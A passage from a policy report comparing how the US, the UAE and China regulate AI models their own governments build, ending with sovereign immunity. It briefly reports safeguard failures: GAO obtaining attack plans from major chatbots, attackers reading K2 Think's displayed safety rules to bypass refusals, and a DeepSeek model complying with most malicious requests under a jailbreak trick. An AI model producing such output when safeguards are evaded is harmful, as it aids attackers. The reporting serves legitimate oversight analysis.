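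The center needs money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and a twentieth of what OpenAI alone has promised to Genesis. It also lacks stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

The new reporting line matters less than it first appears, because the president could already dismiss anyone in charge of the center. But a White House official who wanted to change a finding would previously have had to go through the Commerce Department, where somebody might have objected or kept a record. The center's decline also affects the Department of Energy, because the center chairs the taskforce on national-security testing. If it cannot lead that work properly, the agencies left to do so are mostly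 ones that build AI models or use them for intelligence and war.

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own evaluator, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The GAO published this unwelcome finding about four leading companies while CAISSI was silent. This is some evidence that an evaluator's independence affects what the public gets to read, though it is only one report, and testing safeguards with ordinary requests is much easier than judging weapons physics.

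### The five tests applied

| Test | Department of Energy, including NNSA | NSA | CAISSI | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | None | None | None; one director lasted days | Strong; the president cannot dismiss its head |
| Control of the budget | The president proposes it and Congress approves it; tested companies also donate services | The president proposes it and Congress approves it | The president proposes it and Congress approves it | Congress |
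| Superior separate from the developer's | No; the energy secretary is over both | No for military models; otherwise only below the president | Only below the president | Yes |
| Power over state bodies | Over its own laboratories, but not other agencies | Some, over the security of classified networks | None | It can demand records but not order changes |
| Publication without permission | No | No | No; it has stopped publishing | Yes, except for classified material |

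On paper, the department does well on one part of the fourth test, because the energy secretary can order a national laboratory to shut down a model immediately, which is faster than any outside regulator could act. But the secretary is also responsible for the success of Genesis, so this power is much less useful when the evidence of danger is disputed than when the danger is obvious.

The department's failure on the fifth test is partly justified, since it cannot publish the weapons questions that a model answered correctly. But it could publish other details, such as which models it tested, how long it had to test them, whether it found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it. NNSA has already written a list of warning signs that it could safely share with a private company, so a short public summary of each model evaluation should be possible too.

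## The United Arab Emirates as developer, investor and regulator

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs the council that sets AI policy in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates. He also chairs a company that develops AI models and a fund that owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. At the US Department of Energy, one secretary similarly oversees both the people who build models and the people who test them, but the overlap in Abu Dhabi also includes investment. Tahnoon is a brother of the country's president, who also rules Abu Dhabi. When the council began in January 2024, he was also national security adviser and chaired two large state investment funds, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024).

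### Who builds, who invests and who makes policy

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a public research institute within the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. It trains the Falcon models and lets anyone download most of them. The largest, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, a little over a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

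The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the K2 models. In September 2025, it and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Soon after the release, the security company Adversa AI reported that attackers could read K2 Think's safety rules in the reasoning it displayed and use them to get around its refusals. No Emirati regulator had a duty to look for that flaw beforehand.

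G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, runs data centers and helped develop Jais, an Arabic model. Its investors include Microsoft, which put in $1.5 billion in 2024, and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which founded the investment fund MGX with G42.

The ruler created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council by law. The council develops and carries out policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. That description of its role does not mention safety. Two months after the law was issued, the council announced the creation of MGX, as Lokmat Times reported. The ruler renewed the council's membership in October 2025. The official statement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence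 and Advanced Technology Council*, credits the council with driving AI regulation and says it continues to "spearhead funding, investment, and research programmes".

At least five of the eleven members of Abu Dhabi's AI policy council have posts with a developer or with MGX. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council* lists most of these posts.

| Council member | Posts with developers and investors | Other public role |
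|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | Chairs G42 and MGX | Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general | Runs Mubadala; vice-chair of MGX; chairs MBZUAI's trustees | |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | MGX director; MBZUAI trustee | Chairs the Department of Finance |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general of TII's parent council | Chairs the defense group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; MGX director; founding trustee of MBZUAI | |

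Four of the six people listed as attending MGX's board meeting in May 2026 were members of the AI council (Aletihad, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026*, 2026). Peng Xiao, the head of G42, sits on the council and can therefore help make policy for G42's foreign competitors, none of which has a seat.

### Which rules bind the developers

No Emirati law appears to require developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities before release. The federal government's AI charter is a list of principles with no penalties. The government's official page on it, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists innovation and investment first among the expected outcomes. As of May 2026, the law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, listed no forthcoming AI legislation.

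On December 8, 2026, the federal cabinet announced a decree-law on how federal bodies use AI. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that these bodies may now use AI in official decisions without an amendment to each statute. In return, they must assess the risks before and during use, keep people in charge of discretionary decisions, and tell anyone legally affected by a decision when AI played a substantial part in it. The cabinet will write the detailed controls.

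The law regulates users of AI systems, not developers. It excludes private companies and free zones (business districts with their own rules), according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It also excludes systems that only generate content, analyze information or make suggestions, without being able to take action themselves. Suppose TII built two products on a Falcon model, one that answers tax questions and one that approves and sends refunds. If the federal tax authority used both, the law would cover only the refund system. It would apparently not cover a similar payment system used by a department of the Abu Dhabi government, because the department is not a federal body. TII would have no duties as the developer, though it might acquire some if the tax authority hired it to run the service.

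In October, Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist for Al Bayan, had called for legislation dividing responsibility among those who develop, operate and use AI systems, but the decree-law deals mainly with use.

#### The data-protection law

The federal data-protection law of 2021 could restrict what data developers use in their models. But it exempts government data, government authorities that process personal data, and data held by security and judicial bodies. TII is probably exempt because it is a public institute. The law would normally cover G42, which is a company, unless it developed its models in a free zone with its own data law.

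The law's coverage of private companies has little effect without enforcement. By June 2026 the government had still not issued the implementing rules, and no authority had a clear mandate to supervise private companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The data office that the government had announced never became fully operational.

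A new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, led by the minister of state for AI and reporting to the cabinet, is absorbing that office. Morgan Lewis expects the authority to finish the data rules and begin enforcing them. Its job also includes building national research capacity and AI partnerships, so it too has a dual role.

Two financial free zones, ADGM in Abu Dhabi and the DIFC in Dubai, are stricter. Their data-protection commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions, and the DIFC has had binding rules since 2023 on AI systems that process personal data. These are useful precedents for enforcement, but they cover privacy rather than dangerous capabilities.

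### A shareholder in the companies it hosts and buys from

MGX has invested in three competing American developers. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, joined xAI's $20 billion round, and bought Anthropic shares in several rounds and again when the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson put the unrealized gain on the Anthropic stake at about $20 billion at the November 19 closing price. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired MGX's October board meeting, where directors reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Al Bayan.

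The UAE also hosts AI infrastructure and buys AI services. G42 and OpenAI are partners in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi aims to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, and Singh and Sengupta name Microsoft and G42's cloud company, Core42, as its partners. A safety order against one of these suppliers could interrupt government services as well as lower the value of the state's shares.

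MGX's gain on its Anthropic shares implies that the holding is worth at least $20 billion, so each 1% fall in the share price costs MGX at least $200 million. The Emirates are a small market, and a local ban on Claude would probably have little effect on the price. A credible public finding that Claude was dangerous could lower it much more, because larger countries might act on the finding. The conflict of interest is therefore worse for an Emirati evaluator deciding what to publish than for a regulator deciding what to allow at home.

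Because MGX has backed three rivals, Abu Dhabi has less reason to favor one of them. But Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the emirate relied on outside investors for the first time in MGX's first fund, which closed with $49 billion in commitments. Those investors expect a return, which makes it harder for MGX to accept a loss for the sake of public safety.

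A shareholder could also influence a developer. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard for arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI while Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. Abu Dhabi's minority stake does not let it decide how Anthropic tests Claude, but a developer that hopes to raise more money in the Gulf has a reason to avoid quarreling publicly with governments there.

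### The five tests applied

| Test | Abu Dhabi's AI council | Federal AI and data authority |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | None; the ruler appoints members by resolution | None known; a minister leads it |
| Control of the budget | The Abu Dhabi government, whose finance chief sits on the council and on MGX's board | The federal government |
| Superior separate from the developer's | No; its chairman also chairs G42 and MGX | Only partly; the federal president rules Abu Dhabi |
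| Power over state bodies | Sets policy for the emirate, with no published power to withdraw a model | Over federal bodies; unclear over Abu Dhabi's |
| Publication without permission | None known | None known |

The council does about as badly as Saudi Arabia's data authority on the third test, and its membership makes the conflict of interest more direct. The federal authority appears formally more independent because it does not own Falcon or G42. But to restrict a G42 model, the minister who heads it would have to confront the president's brother over a project of the president's own emirate.

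### Speed, coordination and responsibility

Supporters of the Emirati system can point to its speed. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act. The UAE announced its federal AI authority in June 2026 and a law on government AI less than six months later. It wants to go faster still. A federal white paper in January 2026 described using AI to update regulation continuously, and one lawyer told businesses to expect more frequent changes, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* (2026). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, has said AI will make lawmaking "faster and more precise", according to The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*. AI developers release new models every few months, so a government that can change a rule in weeks has an advantage.

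The UAE has moved quickly mostly to build, invest in and use AI. It set up MGX within two months of creating the AI council, but its data-protection law went more than four years without implementing rules.

A better argument for combining these roles is that it makes coordination easier. If TII found that a new Falcon model gave useful help with biological weapons, Al Bannai could warn the people who control the emirate's money, computing power and security services at a single meeting. An American laboratory would have to get the same warning through several departments.

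The ruler also can't blame an independent commission if something goes wrong, since everyone knows who appointed the people in charge. But the accountability that Chief Justice Roberts valued in *Trump v. Slaughter* depends on elections, and Emiratis can't vote a ruler out of office.

The ruler or Sheikh Tahnoon could probably stop a Falcon or G42 model in an afternoon, so critics are not literally right that nobody inside the system can overrule the developer. But the system lacks an official who has the power to stop a model and no stake in its success. Bad news would have to reach the top through managers whose careers depend on the project. Independent researchers in the country also have reason to keep quiet, because the 2021 cybercrime law, which HSF Kramer lists among the general laws that can apply to AI, punishes people for spreading rumors online or damaging the state's reputation.

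### Chip licenses, contracts and foreign regulators

The US government probably has more power over Emirati AI than any Emirati regulator does, because the UAE's data centers depend on American chips. Since 2023, sellers have needed a US license to export Nvidia's most advanced chips there. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that G42 meet strict security and reporting requirements.

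Those conditions are mainly meant to keep the technology away from China. In a May 2025 agreement with Washington, the UAE promised strong protections against diversion, the passing of chips to forbidden users. American rules from 2024 for trusted foreign data centers suggest what officials check, including physical security, cybersecurity, records of where the chips are and checks on customers. The full terms of G42's license are not public, but the announcement mentioned no tests of the models that G42 might train.

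G42 could guard every approved chip perfectly and still release a dangerous model that no outsider had tested. That matters because the chips are enough to train a very large model. If each sustained 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 35,000 of them would pass 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 22 days.

Washington could make safety tests a condition of future chip licenses, and G42 would have good reason to agree. Under American pressure over its ties with China, the company sold its stakes in Chinese firms and said it would remove Chinese equipment. But the threat of refusing a license works best before the chips are delivered, since they keep running afterwards.

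The American government also has secondary interests. It wants Nvidia to make the sales and the Gulf to choose American technology over Chinese. In 2025, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company partly owned by President Trump's family. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

#### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 came with a binding agreement that the two companies drew up in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Its stated aims are broader than those of a chip license, because the companies promised "responsible" development and use of AI as well as security. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

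The agreement could therefore cover model safety, but its text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible" includes a test for dangerous abilities or who would judge the results. Microsoft also has a conflict of interest as enforcer, because it has a seat on G42's board and owns part of the company it would be penalizing. The agreement may not cover TII, which trains Falcon separately.

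#### The European Union

The EU AI Act deals with model safety more directly than either of these. It applies to foreign providers that place a general-purpose model on the European market, with no general exception for another country's public institutes. If a later Falcon or K2 model crossed the threshold for systemic risk, the European Commission could demand its test results and order it off that market.

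France has some interest in good relations with MGX because its state investment bank, Bpifrance, is planning a large computing campus with MGX and Mistral. However, France cannot give the Commission orders.

A European order would have less effect on a model already in use elsewhere. Even if the Commission removed a Falcon model from the European market, ministries in Abu Dhabi could go on using it. The Commission could also fine TII, but collecting the money from a foreign state institute might be difficult, and a victim who sued abroad could face a claim of sovereign immunity.

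## China's regulation of state-owned and party-linked developers

China, unlike the UAE, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. It also has more state developers, from telecoms carriers to party newspapers. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has more legal power over chatbots than any Emirati body. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the party appoints the heads of the largest state-owned companies. The CAC is therefore not independent of the state's developers, but it could still be strict with them.

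### From training to release

China's main rules on generative AI would apply to a state-owned company such as China Telecom if it offered a chatbot to the public, but not while it used the model only internally. The CAC and six other agencies issued these interim measures in July 2023, and they cover only services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public (AGORA's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Because the exclusion depends on who the users are, a ministry could use a very capable model internally for years without filing anything under the measures or calling the model a security project.

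The company's duties grow once it prepares to launch. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots. The phrase comes from earlier internet rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, traces the same test through China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on deepfakes, in force since January 2023. China Telecom would assess its own model, then apply through the local cyberspace office, which can test the model before the CAC decides. The filing works much like a license because the company has to complete it before launch.

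An app that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration. By October 31, 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

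Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly where people might mistake it for real, and to mark it in the file's metadata, which online platforms must check. In February 2026, regulators cracked down on false content that lacked AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.02.01-2026.02.28）* (2026). Labels can help readers spot fake photographs, but they don't prevent a chatbot from explaining how to attack a power station.

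The measures rely mostly on other laws for penalties. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. An April 2023 draft also included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), which the final text omits. PwC (2023) described the final version as reflecting feedback and showing support for innovation.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, raised the maximum fine for the worst violations to 10 million yuan. It also added an article on AI that provides for state support for research and computing infrastructure, along with stronger risk monitoring.

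China still has no national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up comprehensive AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. The agency also has a dual role. At a July briefing, its spokesman promised faster progress on the AI law and cited a forecast of 4 trillion yuan (over US$550 billion) in new investment in computing networks by 2030, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

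### Who builds the models

China's best-known models come from private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. State developers matter more for their reach than for their models. China Mobile, for example, can offer a chatbot to its roughly one billion mobile customers.

| Link to the state | Examples | Source of the state's influence |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned carriers | China Telecom (TeleChat), China Mobile (Jiutian) | Majority ownership; the party appoints top executives |
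| State-backed institutes | Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public funding and a government role in founding them |
| Party media | The online business of the *People's Daily* | The party owns the newspaper |
| Private companies with state shareholders | iFlytek, Zhipu | Minority stakes, sometimes with a board seat |

State-owned China Mobile builds its own models and also owns part of a competitor, iFlytek, whose Spark model is one of China's better-known chatbots. According to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), China Mobile held about 12% of iFlytek in 2021 and nominates a director. The party newspaper *People's Daily* also has a business that sells content-checking services to other internet companies to help them comply with censorship rules.

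#### A small shareholder with special rights

Cheng and Lim, two legal scholars, examined the Chinese state as an investor, regulator and purchaser. They collected shareholding data by hand for 15 "AI National Champions", using company reports and government announcements as of December 2024. The science ministry had chosen these companies, most of them private, between 2017 and 2019 to lead fields such as speech recognition. Cheng and Lim also read company constitutions and procurement contracts, and interviewed a few people in the industry.

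The state owned an average of 6.17% of each of the 15 companies. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state is mostly a non-controlling shareholder and influences them through board seats, special-rights shares and founders' political ties. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com, for example, have held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body.

Hikvision, a camera maker that was 41.6% state-owned, raises the average considerably. Ten of the 15 companies had no state equity at all, and without Hikvision the average falls to about 3.6%. Cheng and Lim's table shows state equity in five companies, but their text says three, and they describe iFlytek and the insurer Ping An as state-controlled in one place and not in another. A bigger limitation is that the sample leaves out the state carriers and institutes. The finding is good evidence that the state seldom controls the private champions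 through shares, but not that this is true of Chinese AI developers in general.

A special-rights share, often called a "golden share", is usually about 1% of a company. It can carry a board seat and a veto over important decisions, such as investments and executive appointments. The party first proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies that were restructuring. Since then, the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 a company that the fund partly owns took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

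The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews ByteDance's AI services and has a financial link to one of its companies. That link matters little because the CAC's fund holds only part of a 1% stake. The state's board seat matters more, since a regulator might hesitate to condemn a decision that the state's director had approved.

### The regulator's own model

The clearest case of a Chinese regulator building a model is the CAC's. In May 2024 the China Cyberspace Research Institute, which is part of the CAC, launched a language model trained mainly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, along with other official writing on internet policy. It could answer questions, outline reports, summarize information and translate between Chinese and English, according to Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*. The system was closed and still in internal testing.

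The interim measures do not apply to the model while the institute only tests it internally, under Article 2. If the institute offered the model to the public, it would have to file it with its own parent body, the CAC. Saudi Arabia's data authority was in a similar position with ALLaM before HUMAIN took over the model, but it was mainly enforcing a privacy law. The CAC would be judging whether its own model followed the party line, which it also enforces.

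The model is probably harmless, since a tool that summarizes speeches is far from the frontier. The CAC's secondary interest in it is political, because a mistake about Xi would embarrass the officials in charge. They therefore have a strong reason to check its political output but little reason to test what else it can do. The CAC's magazine said the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" ensured good output, but good training material does not guarantee that a model handles hostile questions safely.

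The same arrangement would be much more worrying for a powerful model. On the five tests of independence, the CAC does well only on power over state bodies, and only when those bodies offer services to the public. The party can replace the CAC's head, the government controls its budget, and it shares a superior with the state's developers. The CAC also cannot publish a finding that the party wants to keep secret.

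### Does the CAC go easier on state developers?

The interim measures do not exempt state-owned companies or institutes, and some have gone through the filing process. Two of the first eight approvals, made public on August 31, 2023, went to state research bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Private companies such as Baidu and ByteDance received approval on the same day. China Mobile said in January 2024 that its Jiutian model had completed filing.

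The filing records list services that passed, but not those that the CAC rejected or sent back for changes, so outsiders cannot compare approval rates or waiting times. State developers might pass more easily because of favoritism, or because they are already more careful about politics.

Penalties are similarly hard to interpret, because most providers are private, so most offenders would be private even if regulators were impartial. In the public cases, the offenders have often been small private companies. In 2024, for instance, local regulators in Chongqing acted against companies that offered access to ChatGPT without an assessment or filing. In January 2026 an appeal court heard what Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.01.01-2026.01.31）* (2026) called China's first case of an AI provider sentenced over pornographic content.

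The written law is more lenient toward government bodies. Under the Cybersecurity Law, when a government body fails to protect its own network, a higher-level body orders a correction and the officials responsible face discipline, while a company can face a fine. This leniency could benefit a ministry running its own public chatbot, but not China Telecom, which is a company.

#### Holding back to help the industry

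Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that China's AI rules are more lenient than they look. In her view, they give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and officials that the state wants the industry to grow. The leniency may help Chinese developers in the short run, but she warns that the rules could fall too far behind the technology and lead to an accident.

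The interim measures partly support her view. They provide for "tolerant and cautious" regulation and exclude internal development, and the fines in an earlier draft were removed. The planning, industry and science ministries, which are responsible for promoting AI, all signed them. The CAC itself listed the filing of more than 700 AI products among China's technology "breakthroughs", according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Treating approvals as an achievement gives the CAC a reason to keep granting them.

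City governments have the same incentive. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) that the city accounts for 30% of the country's filed models. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) announced vouchers toward the cost of computing power, model use and training data. Different offices handle the subsidies and the first review of filings, but they answer to the same city leadership.

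Cheng and Lim found that local governments sometimes delay or relax rules for companies they want to attract. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who would be liable for a crash. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Shaanxi province let the retailer JD.com test drone deliveries well before national regulators approved them. Both companies are private, and Cheng and Lim's table shows no state equity in either. A company in China can therefore get lenient treatment without state ownership if it is useful to local officials.

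Buying from these companies could make the state more lenient still, because a police force that relies on a company's software would suffer if a regulator suspended it. But the two procurement contracts that Cheng and Lim describe in most detail have strict terms on data. Yitu, which sold facial recognition to railway police, had to hand over its custom source code and delete the police data. Huawei, which runs cloud services for Sichuan province, faces a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it fails to return and destroy the data. Earlier research suggested that access to government data helps such companies innovate. Cheng and Lim think public money and demanding specifications explain more of this innovation, though they accept that officials may share data informally.

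#### The most closely supervised developers

One could equally argue that party control makes state developers the most closely supervised of all. The party can dismiss the head of China Telecom, which threatens that person more than a fine on the company would. A state-owned carrier also has internal party committees and can't move its headquarters to a friendlier city. If its chatbot insulted Xi, its managers would probably be punished severely, and the public might never hear about it.

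The CAC has also been harsh with companies China was once proud of. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. The fine is evidence that the CAC can be strict, but Didi is private, so the CAC might not treat a state company the same way.

Both theories predict few public penalties against state developers. If the CAC protected them, it would not punish them, and if the party disciplined them internally, the CAC would seldom need to. Evidence that a state developer delayed a launch after failing a safety test, or that a manager lost a job over such a failure, would help distinguish the theories, but the authorities rarely publish this information.

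Zhang's theory and the party-control theory can each be right about different risks. The state can be lenient about driverless taxis and training data while being very strict about political speech. In that case, safety depends on which risks the state supervises closely.

### Supervision of content and supervision of safety

The supervision mostly concerns content. Zou and Zhang write that the interim measures deal particularly with the safety and security of information content. In *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, Ito and Takaguchi (2024) compared Chinese and foreign language models and found signs that Chinese developers were also training theirs to avoid politically sensitive questions. In a November 2025 experiment described by Just Security, the media research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek's chatbot contained more information about labor organizing in China than ChatGPT or Gemini, but suppressed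 it more aggressively. The developer had trained or filtered the model to withhold this information.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for the security assessment that providers must pass, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", a category that covers violence and obscenity as well as subversion and separatism. Nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover commercial wrongdoing, harm to people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

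A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 50 must cover each of the first 17 risks, which concern socialist values or discrimination, for a minimum of 850 questions on those topics. Each of the other risks needs at least 20. The document tells providers to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but none of the 31 risks is specifically about these dangers.

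The pass mark is also designed for moderating content. Human reviewers check at least 1,000 answers, of which 90% must be acceptable, so a model could give 100 bad answers and still pass this part. That may be reasonable for rude or inaccurate remarks, but it is a poor standard for weapons, where a single complete set of instructions could be enough to cause serious harm.

Some of this work carries over. Chinese developers have to build filters, red-team their models, keep records and respond to a regulator that can suspend them, and they could use the same methods on dangerous abilities. The CAC already has the staff and legal powers to demand such tests. But practice at blocking political answers doesn't automatically make a model refuse other harmful requests. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with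 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

That result deserves some suspicion because the center belongs to a department that promotes American AI. The center also tested a downloadable version of the model, which may have lacked the filters on DeepSeek's own app. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and anyone could download the same version. DeepSeek is a private company, so the test isn't evidence about state ownership, but it suggests that a developer can work under China's content rules and still release a model with weak safeguards.

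Chinese researchers and officials distinguish between the two kinds of supervision. *M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese set of safety tests by 杨, 程 and colleagues, treats "content safety" and "functional safety" as separate layers. One of the organizations behind it is a company that the *People's Daily* business set up with a state research institute, so even a party-media company is involved in testing more than content. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for handling severe risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In September 2025 the standards committee issued a governance framework that covers similar risks.

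Both frameworks are voluntary. The Shanghai laboratory does more than the law requires, but it is also a developer, and it decides for itself whether its next model is too dangerous to finish. The planned AI law could change that if its life-cycle standards are binding and apply before a model reaches the public. If lawmakers keep the exclusion in Article 2, a state institute could still train a powerful model for a ministry without showing it to the CAC.

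## Sovereign immunity and liability for harm from government-built AI

A patient harmed by a government's AI model doesn't need the regulator's permission to sue, which makes lawsuits a useful check on a state that both develops and regulates AI. The victim has a strong incentive to prove that the developer was careless, and a judge can order the developer to hand over its test records. Tort law makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. It aims to compensate victims and deter harm, as Contino and Kuersten explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023).

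Sovereign immunity bars lawsuits against a government without its consent, so a government that builds an AI model also decides when people harmed by the model can sue the government. The same rule protected the US Department of Energy from Ohio's fines.

Even where a government has consented to be sued, damages may not deter it much. In the United States, a standing fund pays most judgments, so the agency at fault usually loses nothing from its own budget. The government paid $525 million under its main tort law in fiscal year 2022, which is less than it spent in an average hour that year. Officials may worry more about the evidence that comes out in court than about the money.

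### The Federal Tort Claims Act

Until 1946, people injured by federal employees usually had to ask Congress for a private bill. Congress considered more than 1,700 such bills in 1939 and 1940 and enacted more than 300. The Federal Tort Claims Act replaced this system with a limited right to sue. Under the Act, the United States is liable if a private person would be under the law of the state where the wrongful act took place. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a family to continue a suit over a mistaken FBI raid on their house. It held that the government can be liable even when its agents were furthering federal policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

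The Federal Tort Claims Act gives the government more protection from liability than a company has. A judge decides the case without a jury, and the victim has to prove negligence or some other wrongful act. Many states hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, even if they were careful, but victims cannot sue the United States on that basis.

The act's broadest exception protects any "discretionary function", even if an official abused the discretion. Courts apply it in two steps, first asking whether the official had a choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a child caught polio from a vaccine, and the family said regulators had licensed it without first getting test data the law required. The regulators had no discretion to skip that step, so the exception did not bar the suit.

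If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether policy considerations could have influenced it, as when an agency weighs safety against cost. The official need not have thought about policy. *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) concerned regulators who had helped run a failing savings bank. The Supreme Court held that even day-to-day decisions can qualify for the exception, and that when the rules give an official discretion, courts must presume the official used it on policy grounds. The exception does not cover plain carelessness, such as Contino and Kuersten's example of an inspector who takes a smoke break instead of checking a machine. In reported cases after 1991, the government won about 76% of the time when it relied on this exception.

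The discretionary function exception protects regulators as well as developers. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that victims of aircraft fires could not sue over the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to spot-check aircraft designs. A suit claiming that CAISI had tested a model too lightly would probably fail for the same reason, because no law specifies which tests it must run. Congress could make such suits possible by writing specific duties into law, as it did for vaccines.

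### Combat, soldiers and secrets

The combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities "during time of war". If the army killed a bystander in wartime because a targeting model misread a photograph, the family could not sue the United States. A separate exception for claims arising in a foreign country would usually bar the suit too.

Under the *Feres* doctrine, which the Supreme Court created in 1950, service members cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. One of the original claims was over a 30-inch towel that an Army surgeon had left in a soldier's stomach. A soldier misdiagnosed by a military hospital's faulty AI would probably lose too. Since 2019 Congress has let service members bring malpractice claims to the Defense Department, but the department itself decides these claims against its own hospitals.

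Even when no immunity bars a claim, the state-secrets privilege can defeat it by letting the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The government can also assert the privilege when a victim sues a private company, so someone harmed by a model developed from weapons research might never learn how the laboratory tested it.

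### Contractors

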